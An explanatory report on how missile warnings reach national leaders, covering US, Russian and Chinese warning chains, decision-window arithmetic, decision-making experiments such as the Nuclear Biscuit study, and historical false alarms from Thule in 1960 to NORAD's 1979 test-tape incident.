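# Short decision windows and fabricated warning data in nuclear command

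## How a missile warning reaches the person who decides

The largest nuclear powers use satellites and radars to watch for missile launches, so that their leaders can learn of an attack before it lands. A land-based missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine off the coast can arrive much sooner. The United States and Russia have long kept the option of firing back before the incoming missiles land, and China appears to be acquiring it. A leader who uses this option relies on sensor data alone, because nothing has exploded yet. If the warning is a false alarm, the supposed retaliation starts a nuclear war. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which the system fails to report a real attack or people dismiss the report. The incoming warheads may then destroy much of the country's retaliatory force.

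The best-known false alarms came from accidents such as failed electronics and misread sensor returns. A fabricated signal is false data that someone created to look like evidence of an attack or of the intent to attack, and the checks that catch accidents may not catch it. Militaries are also looking to AI to help interpret warning data. A leader's ability to tell a true warning from a false one under those conditions depends a good deal on the route the warning takes and who can question it along the way.

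### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American version includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. Most of these also serve conventional operations.

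In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan explains that US doctrine distinguishes "nuclear command and control", the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. He adds that many intelligence and conventional systems outside NC3's formal boundary also feed information into it. In the United States the president alone holds this authority, while India and Pakistan place it in councils led by their prime ministers.

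### From the launch to the warning centre

Much of what the public knows about the American warning chain comes from two official documents. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alerts in one week. The newer document is SI 534-16, an instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of American nuclear forces. It dates from September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director went through the text in detail: Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, warns that Strategic Command may have superseded it, though he thinks the basic design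 still holds. (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation.)

If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites are the first to detect it, from the heat of its burning motor. The system then compares the missile's infrared signature with those of earlier launches. The current American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* lists six of them in orbit since 2011, plus SBIRS sensors on four host satellites and perhaps one satellite still working from the older Defense Support Program. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a planned replacement generation and an additional layer of warning satellites in low orbit.

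A control station at Buckley, Colorado, turns the satellite data into event reports and sends them to the warning centres. The same station and satellites also serve a separate warning system for short-range missiles in regional wars. Hayes points out that a fault or intrusion in the shared equipment could therefore affect both systems.

The missile's motor burns for only a few minutes. After that, ground radars have to find the missile itself as it climbs into view and calculate where it will land. SI 534-16 lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. It also lists an older radar, which Barbara Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) places in North Dakota. Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, modelled the warning system for her master's thesis, and her account of its procedures is among the most detailed available to the public.

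In 1980 missile warning data went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup to the Pentagon centre. The satellites and the main coastal radars fed all four directly. The other sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, an officer at any of the other three posts could therefore compare the direct sensor feed with NORAD's processed version.

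The commander of NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, assesses for the president whether North America is under attack, and with what confidence. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas. Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft and takes over any assessment that the responsible command cannot make.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

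Strategic Command's SI 534-16 divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a real event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means analysing the event's location and direction to decide whether it threatens US interests. A missile threat is anything that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer link or by voice.

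Each role can fail differently. A detection error can make sunlight look like a rocket. A discrimination error can make a real rocket on a harmless course appear to be headed for Oregon. A notification error can produce a warning of missiles that no sensor reported. Someone planting a fabricated signal could also target any of these roles, and the evidence needed to expose it would depend on which one they chose. For example, a forged message would have no sensor data behind it, while a decoy rocket would produce real sensor data.

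The instruction acknowledges that tuning the system can change the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. It also repeatedly requires warning information to be "unambiguous". Hayes finds the two hard to reconcile and thinks that planning around unambiguous information is often misleading. His criticism is reasonable, since people in the chain also confer a good deal, which would have little purpose if the data left no doubt.

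### The three conferences

When sensors report a possible threat, the command posts confer. Hart and Goldwater describe three formal conferences, each with more senior people than the one before.

The *missile display conference* links the duty officers at the command posts, and Marsh writes that any of them could call one. In *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account from Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's centre opens the call while NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites and then tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. If a site's own display is blank, the operators look for a fault in their equipment. If it matches NORAD's data, the commander treats the report as a threat and passes it up the chain of command.

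The *threat assessment conference* brings in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. They try to determine what the threat is and can order first steps to protect forces, such as readying bombers for take-off. These steps are reversible. Even bombers that take off on warning fly to holding positions and wait for an order to attack or return, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

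The *missile attack conference* includes the president. No one had convened one by October 1980. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), also knew of none in the United States.

NORAD figures in Marsh's thesis show roughly how much the lower levels filter out. Between 1977 and 1983, the command posts held almost 17,800 routine display conferences, many of them about harmless events or changes to the sensors. They held another 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, and escalated to a threat assessment conference six times.

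One of the six concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. According to a declassified record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the launches were ordinary except that the predicted landing area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The warning system had detected the launches correctly, but the destination was uncertain, so NORAD and the Pentagon's centre called a threat assessment conference. It ended five minutes later, once they knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

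Sources disagree about what it takes for a warning report to reach a threat assessment conference. In the model that Barrett and colleagues use, a second sensor system must corroborate the report. Marsh describes a looser rule, in which agreement between NORAD and the reporting site is enough, and the commander may go ahead before a different kind of sensor has reported. Early practice was looser than either rule. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and the first half of 1980, one followed a report from a single radar and two followed false data inside NORAD's own computer and communications equipment. Marsh notes that procedures changed afterwards.

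In both accounts, the last step normally requires "high confidence" from the NORAD commander, though Marsh says a commander short of time might bring in the president with only low confidence. The conference names may also have changed, since SI 534-16 mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

### Two kinds of physics

High confidence in a warning depends on dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must both indicate an attack. In practice, these are infrared satellites, which detect heat from a burning missile motor, and radar, which detects radio waves reflected off an object in flight.

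A second satellite of the same type provides a backup if one fails and helps locate the missile more precisely. It is less useful against false alarms from things that look like a rocket plume in infrared, since what looks like a plume to one sensor may well look like one to another. Radar avoids this problem because a patch of glare returns no radar echo on a ballistic path. Radar has its own sources of error, such as an old rocket body falling out of orbit, but that object has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. For satellites and radar to produce the same false alarm by accident, two unrelated errors would have to occur within minutes of each other and roughly match in launch point and target.

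Marsh estimated how often two false alarms would occur close enough together to prompt a launch. She assumed that satellites and radars together produce one serious false alarm a year, arriving at random. If λ is that rate per minute, the chance that another false alarm follows within k minutes is 1 − e^(−λk), which for small values is close to λk. She allowed 27 minutes, the 30-minute flight of a land-based missile less three minutes to carry out a launch order. The chance is therefore 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, and the average wait for such a coincidence is roughly 19,500 years. She thought this underestimated the wait, because her method also counts pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor. If an alarm from one kind of sensor were enough, the wait for a mistaken launch could be as short as a year, provided the president chose to fire.

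The 19,500-year figure holds only if the errors are independent. A fault in computers that handle both data streams can corrupt both at once. A person who fabricates evidence can time the pieces to coincide, a coincidence that is almost impossible under the calculation's assumptions. A real rocket on a harmless mission produces true readings on both sensors, and dual phenomenology can show that the rocket exists but not why someone launched it.

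The rule may also have been looser in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radars. Positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one false alarm from one kind of sensor could therefore be enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Blair was describing Cold War practice, and it is not publicly known whether any of it survives. If it does, the rule protects least against false warnings during a crisis, when they would be most dangerous.

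### Launch on warning and riding out

Once the report arrives, the president chooses between launching on warning and riding out the attack. Launching on warning, in its broad sense, means launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence before the first enemy warhead explodes. Riding out the attack means waiting until it has landed and then retaliating with the forces that survive.

US officials usually prefer the phrase "launch under attack" to "launch on warning", and some authors distinguish the two. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" when one family of sensors is enough evidence and "launch under attack" when both satellites and radars must report. Marsh makes nearly the same distinction in terms of low and high confidence, and wrote in 1985 that the United States had a launch-under-attack policy but not a launch-on-warning policy. She also collected rival definitions. John Steinbruner,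 another scholar of nuclear command, treated the terms as equivalent. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether a country has a launch-on-warning policy while agreeing on every fact about its forces, so it is safer to ask how many kinds of sensor must report before a launch.

The stricter standard takes longer to meet, which leaves less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia apply it in calm periods but require only one kind of sensor in a crisis. They acknowledge that this is disputed, and that defence planners may encourage the uncertainty to complicate an enemy's plans. Leaders who can launch on warning are not obliged to, and in the model some who receive a convincing warning do not.

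### What is known of Russia and China

Russia also combines satellites with radars. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that Russian procedures are roughly equivalent to American ones, relying largely on writing from the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the older literature they quote suggests real differences. Russian radars can trigger a "missile attack" signal without the satellites, though the criteria may then be stricter and the tracking time longer. In a crisis, the satellite signal may matter less than usual for activating Kazbek, the communication system that carries the leadership's orders. They also report that Russian doctrine allowed for a first strike in response to an attack on key parts of the warning or command system. These sources are a weak guide to the satellites and radars Russia operates today, or to how its officers weigh their signals.

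The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, a December 2025 report to Congress, assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it likens to launch on warning. China probably added two satellites with likely infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars "probably can corroborate" the alert. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require.

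Analysts draw different conclusions from this. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Matt Korda (2026) reads the passage as a sign that China is developing a system like those of the United States and Russia, with dual phenomenology as the check. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) agree that China can perform such a check but argue that it probably does not require one. They point to Chinese military writing that favors fast reaction, and to research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one result and can hide which sensor reported what.

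Both sides accept that China has the two kinds of sensor, but they disagree mostly about whether a Chinese commander must wait for the radar. The Pentagon's wording supports Korda on the equipment but does not settle that question. Richter and Tom's case is suggestive, but it relies on what Chinese journals leave out, and a military could well keep its launch criteria out of journals. They concede that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

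## The decision window and what sets its length

The decision window is the time a leader has between receiving an assessed warning and the last moment at which forces could still carry out an order before the attack lands. It is what remains of the missile's flight after subtracting every other step:

decision window = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening the leader) − (sending and executing the order)

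Barrett and colleagues call this quantity "decision time". It ends at what they call the "use-it-or-lose-it point", after which the incoming attack could prevent a coordinated counterattack. They estimate that decision time is up to half an hour for an intercontinental missile, in what they describe as an optimistic case, and effectively zero for a missile fired from a submarine or from very near the border. Half an hour is generous because it is about the missile's whole flight time, which leaves almost no time for the other steps.

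### The time budget

Estimates vary for how long the last step, executing the order, takes. The nuclear security organisation NTI gives 2 minutes for American land-based missiles and 12 for missiles on submarines. Marsh allowed 3 minutes, and *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) gives at least 5. If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 25 to 28 minutes if the president fires only land-based missiles, and 18 if submarines must also fire before the attack lands. In that time, satellites have to detect the attack, officers have to assess the warning and brief the president by telephone, and the president has to decide.

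Less is public about the earlier steps. For the satellite alert, the Pentagon's figure of three to four minutes for China is a rough guide, since American satellites are presumably no slower. Falcone and colleagues give the crew at the Buckley control station less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, but that figure comes from a fictional scene, which they say they developed from open sources.

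Basic physics gives a rough flight time for a submarine missile. A projectile that travels a distance R takes √(2R tan θ / g) to land, where θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the submarine is 2,000 kilometres from its target and launches at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, the flight takes just under 11 minutes. The formula treats the Earth as flat and ignores the time during which the motor burns, so a real flight would take slightly longer.

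| Step (minutes) | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile from 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 11 |
| Satellite detection and alert | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Crew evaluates and reports | 2 | 2 |
| Forces carry out the order (land-based missiles) | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Left for officers to confer, reach the president and get a decision | 19 to 23 | 0 to 4 |

These figures come from different countries and decades, so the totals are approximate. The last row also includes the time spent on conferences. The threat assessment conference of March 1980 took five minutes. If conferring and reaching the president take about that long, the president has some 14 to 18 minutes to decide about an intercontinental missile. For a submarine missile, the time runs out before the president joins the call, which is consistent with Barrett and colleagues' "effectively zero".

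The calculation assumes that a satellite report is enough. Waiting for radar as well would shorten the window, so Barrett and colleagues consider the two-sensor standard more vulnerable to attacks with short flight times.

The deadline also depends on the target, since an attack can disable command and communications as well as destroy missiles in their silos. An attacker could aim a few submarine missiles at command posts and launch the rest from another continent. The first warhead able to cut off the president would then set the deadline, even if the warheads aimed at the silos arrived 20 minutes later.

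### Other deadlines

The crew's two minutes are a procedural deadline within the assessment step, and are easy to confuse with the president's window, which depends on the missile's flight time. A crew that cannot explain an alarm in two minutes can report it with its doubts, and others can keep checking until the president's window closes. A president who has not ordered a launch by then has in effect chosen to ride out any attack.

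Many nuclear decisions have no such deadline. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) lists several that could arise as a regional conventional war escalates, including whether to use a few nuclear weapons first and how to respond if the enemy does. With no missile on its way, a leader may have days to think about them. President Truman's decision to bomb Japan was one of these slower decisions. Bad information can mislead a leader in either case, but when there are days to decide, someone can check it with the source.

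### What shortens the window

The most straightforward way to shorten the window is to launch from closer. In the formula above, flight time grows with the square root of distance, so moving the submarine from 2,000 to 1,000 kilometres away cuts the flight from about 11 minutes to 7.5. The other steps take as long as before, so the leader loses all of that time. For the same reason, cutting a 30-minute flight by a third, to 20 minutes, cuts a 15-minute window by two thirds, to 5 minutes.

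A flatter trajectory also shortens the flight. If the submarine 2,000 kilometres away fires at 20 degrees instead of 45, the flight time falls by about 40 percent, to roughly 6.5 minutes. The missile needs about a quarter more speed to cover the same distance, so a given missile must carry less or be fired from closer in. It also stays lower, so radar detects it later, which can delay confirmation.

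A rocket carries a hypersonic glider up and releases it, and the glider then descends into the upper atmosphere, where it can steer as it glides. It is unlikely to arrive sooner than an ordinary intercontinental warhead over the same long distance, because those warheads also travel at hypersonic speeds and air resistance slows the glider down. Infrared satellites can still see the rocket, but ground radar sees the glider over the curve of the Earth later than it would see an ordinary warhead.

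An object at height h rises above the horizon at a distance of √(2rh + h²), where r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. That distance is about 3,700 kilometres for a warhead 1,000 kilometres up and about 800 for a glider at 50 kilometres. If both travel at 6 kilometres a second, a radar detects the warhead about ten minutes before it passes overhead and the glider only about two. A leader who insists on radar confirmation could therefore have around eight fewer minutes to respond to the glider, unlike one who would act on satellite warning alone, who loses no time.

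Gliders also make the target less certain. Radar operators can calculate where a ballistic warhead will land from a short stretch of its path, but a glider may turn afterward. Officers could know that a weapon is coming and still not know which country it is heading for. More time would help only if it let them check the glider's course again.

Losing the warning satellites would shorten the decision window and make an attack harder to confirm. The first report would come from radar, probably several minutes later for an intercontinental missile. No second kind of sensor would be available to check the radar, so a country that requires both would have to accept radar alone or ride out the attack. Officers would meanwhile have to work out whether the satellites had failed or an enemy had disabled them.

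Falcone and colleagues add two causes of short decision windows that are unrelated to the missile. A capable enemy could tamper with the warning data to hide real missiles, which would delay the assessment and shorten the window just as a closer submarine would. They also argue that officers now have to combine satellite warnings with growing amounts of radar and intelligence data, which takes time. Commanders could avoid some of this second delay by choosing to wait for fewer inputs. Falcone and colleagues expect machine learning to relieve some of the pressure but introduce new errors.

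### What lengthens it

If satellites already detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, faster detection could lengthen the decision window by at most 90 seconds. Intelligence about preparations for an attack could arrive hours earlier, but a country also makes such preparations for an exercise or because it fears being attacked itself.

More time could probably be saved in the steps between the first alert and the president. Holding the conferences and reaching the president may together take five minutes or more, and better communications could shorten both. For a missile launched from a submarine, saving those minutes could determine whether there is any decision window. The United States also plans low-orbit satellites that keep tracking a missile after its motor burns out, which could help officers work out sooner where a glider is going. If they use infrared, however,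 they do not replace radar as a check based on different physics.

A faster launch procedure would also lengthen the decision window. Cutting the procedure from five minutes to two would give the president three more minutes to think, but would leave less time for anyone to notice a mistaken order. Forces and a chain of command that could survive the attack would lengthen the window more, because the president would no longer have to order retaliation before the first explosion.

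### The Nuclear Biscuit study

A virtual-reality simulation provides some evidence about what people do with a window of this length. In the simulation, built by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace research institute in Hamburg, the participant is the US president during an apparent nuclear attack. It is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card of codes that presidents use to identify themselves when giving a launch order. In *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner (2020) explained that they built it because deterrence theory assumes that leaders can weigh costs and benefits rationally, while research on decision making suggests that people under stress often rely on emotion, habit and rules of thumb.

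*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a VR scenario in which an alarm sounds and an officer takes the president to a secure facility, where a clock is counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. The president is given three recommended attack options, the mildest of which is predicted to cause 5 to 15 million casualties. If the president hesitates, the voice becomes more insistent.

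The journalist Julian Borger took part and describes in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021) how hard it was to concentrate on the written options while people shouted at him from the screens and through his earpiece. The largest option would kill up to 45 million people. Absorbing information evidently takes up some of the 15 minutes, which leaves less time for thinking.

The main study ran from September to December 2021. According to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, ran one experiment and two controlled observations, and then interviewed the participants. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in a public data archive, with release delayed until December 2025.

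Two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when warned that the attack might be a false alarm. Riles reports this main result in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, but doesn't give the number of participants or separate results for students and professionals. Readers therefore can't tell how precise the two-thirds figure is or whether the professionals were any more cautious than the students. Riles also says the participants had seven or eight minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-minute clock unless the shorter figure excludes the briefing.

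Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide during an incoming strike. That seems plausible, but launching is not in itself evidence of irrationality. Someone who believed the warning and thought retaliation was necessary for deterrence might launch after calm reflection. To show that the short clock caused the launches, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who had an hour to think in the same crisis. Participants also knew nobody would die, and they had neither a president's preparation nor a president's own advisers. The project's partner and main supporter, Global Zero, campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, which is another reason to want the full counts.

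### How the list of options affects the choice

The three written options in the Nuclear Biscuit were all attacks. A president can always decline to launch, but someone with a few minutes and three sheets of paper may not think of it. Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. The extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties.

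Weiner thinks these people wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to reject all the options in front of them. Alternatively, listing "no launch" may have suggested that the advisers considered it acceptable. Either way, the effect matters for a real president, who would also choose from a list that someone else had drawn up. Its size is less clear. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, write that "many" people choose not to launch when the option is explicit and that "most" choose some kind of retaliation when it is absent, but they give no percentages.

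The results of a larger experiment have been published, though it concerns one of the slower decisions. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues, reports a survey of 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States was going to win, but in most versions a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and save American troops. About half the participants chose between continuing the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. For the others, the strike would kill 2 million. Everyone then chose again with both strikes available.

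Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent once the smaller one was added. Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Earlier descriptions of the research, including Scientific American's, attributed the change to a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. In the published study, the researchers reject that explanation for their main result, because support rose when they added the *better* option.

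Fixed views can explain part of the rise. Someone who would accept 100,000 deaths to save the troops but not 2 million could say so only in the second round. But by then both groups had the same three options, and the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. Fixed views alone should therefore have produced about the same level of support in each group. Support differed by almost eight percentage points, which suggests that seeing the 2-million-death strike first made the smaller one easier to accept. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain".

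These participants had no countdown and faced no incoming missile, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a 15-minute window. Daniel Post, one of the researchers, is a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott argue that presidents are open to the same biases as everyone else and that time pressure can worsen those biases. Experience might partly protect a president, but a short window also leaves less chance to question the list or ask for something not on it.

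The wording of a "no launch" option also matters, because it could mean never retaliating or riding out the attack and retaliating later. A president might reject the first and accept the second but, with only minutes to decide, might not think to ask which one the advisers meant.

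## False alarms on record and what exposed them

Public records, many of them declassified, show how people handled several false alarms with only minutes to decide. The alarms had four kinds of cause: natural noise, faulty equipment, misread real events, and artificial data in a live system. The table groups the main cases by cause. The Hawaii case was an alert to the public, not a launch warning.

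| Alarm | What produced the false data | How far it travelled | Time to resolve | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Natural noise: radar echoes from the moon | NORAD | Unclear, but short | Context |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Natural noise: sunlight on clouds | Duty officer and his superiors | Roughly 15 minutes | One officer's doubt, then no radar contact |
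| NORAD, June 1980 | Equipment fault: a computer chip | Threat assessment conference | Minutes | No sensor reports, conflicting displays |
| Oregon coast, October 1979 | Real event: a falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference | Minutes | No second radar report, no impact |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Real event: a research launch | President Yeltsin | Minutes | The rocket's path |
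| NORAD, November 1979 | Artificial data: a test scenario | Threat assessment conference | 6 to 8 minutes | No satellite or radar reports |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Artificial data: an alert sent during a drill | The public | 3 minutes for officials, 38 for the public | A check with the military |

### Moonrise and sunlight

The American radar station at Thule, Greenland, raised a false alarm in its first week. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that on 5 October 1960 the station signalled a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar was picking up echoes from the moon. Radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to a later pulse will place the object far too close. The 99.9 percent presumably measured how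 well the echoes met the computer's criteria for missiles, which did not allow for the moon.

Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which might have helped. According to the official Air Force history, Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, planners wanted to pair wide search radars with tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms. To stay within a spending limit, the Air Force opened the station on 1 October with four search radars and no tracker. Contractors finished the first tracker in July 1961.

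The check therefore came from outside the station. In the usual account, the officer in charge at NORAD asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States unlikely. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the alarm put NORAD on its highest alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that people quickly understood the alarm to be false.

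Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. Investigators later concluded that the alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which had lined up with a satellite's view of an American missile field.

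In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and had not fully trusted a system that had only recently entered service. Soviet radars detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would have taken perhaps 15 minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Until then he relied mostly on judgement, and he later put his odds of being right at about 50-50.

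The political context gave him less reason to doubt the alarm than it had given NORAD in 1960. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described the agency's "main objective" from 1981 as not to miss an enemy's preparations for nuclear attack. By 1983 Andropov led the country. Other documents show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn. An officer who shared that fear would have found the alarm easier to believe.

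### A falling rocket and a research launch

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre added a White House military aide, Colonel William Odom, to a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it was "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

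According to Odom, the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called the defence secretary, the country's most senior general and Brzezinski. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The lack of confirmation was useful evidence even though a second radar is the same kind of sensor, since a real missile should have shown up on more than one. Waiting for the impact time carried little risk because the supposed target was open sea. Waiting would have been a much worse test if the radar had predicted an impact in Washington.

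The Norwegian case also began with a real rocket, a large research vehicle that scientists launched from Norway's coast on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. On Russian radars it resembled the opening of an American attack, as Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. This is the only launch warning in the table known to have reached a head of state.

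Within minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice, which better sensors could not have replaced, never reached the radar crews.

### The faulty chip

The June 1980 alarms began in equipment that NORAD used to send its results to other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

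At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display.

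Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. A NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), mentions sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000, and a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May. The telephone call mattered because NORAD had no display of its own outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the false data their equipment was sending to everyone else.

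The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level itself triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, and it left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong. According to the National Security Archive, the plane stayed in the air for several hours.

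Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced the alarm. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference. NORAD later changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

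### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system and appeared on screens at several command posts. Nobody is known to have meant any harm, but the officers faced much the same problem as they would have with a deliberately faked signal.

The simulated attack was far more convincing than the faulty chip's random 2s. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Checking whether an apparent attack made military sense helped in June 1980, but it would have been little use here because the scenario's designers had meant the attack to make sense.

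Sensor data exposed the false alarm at NORAD. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed within a minute that something was wrong.

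Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare it was confident there was no attack. The six- and eight-minute figures may mark different decisions. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

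NORAD's inquiry never established that someone had loaded the wrong tape, though newspapers reported it and many later accounts repeat it. NORAD's commander wrote in a 1980 letter, released by the National Security Archive, that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that NORAD had since moved its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

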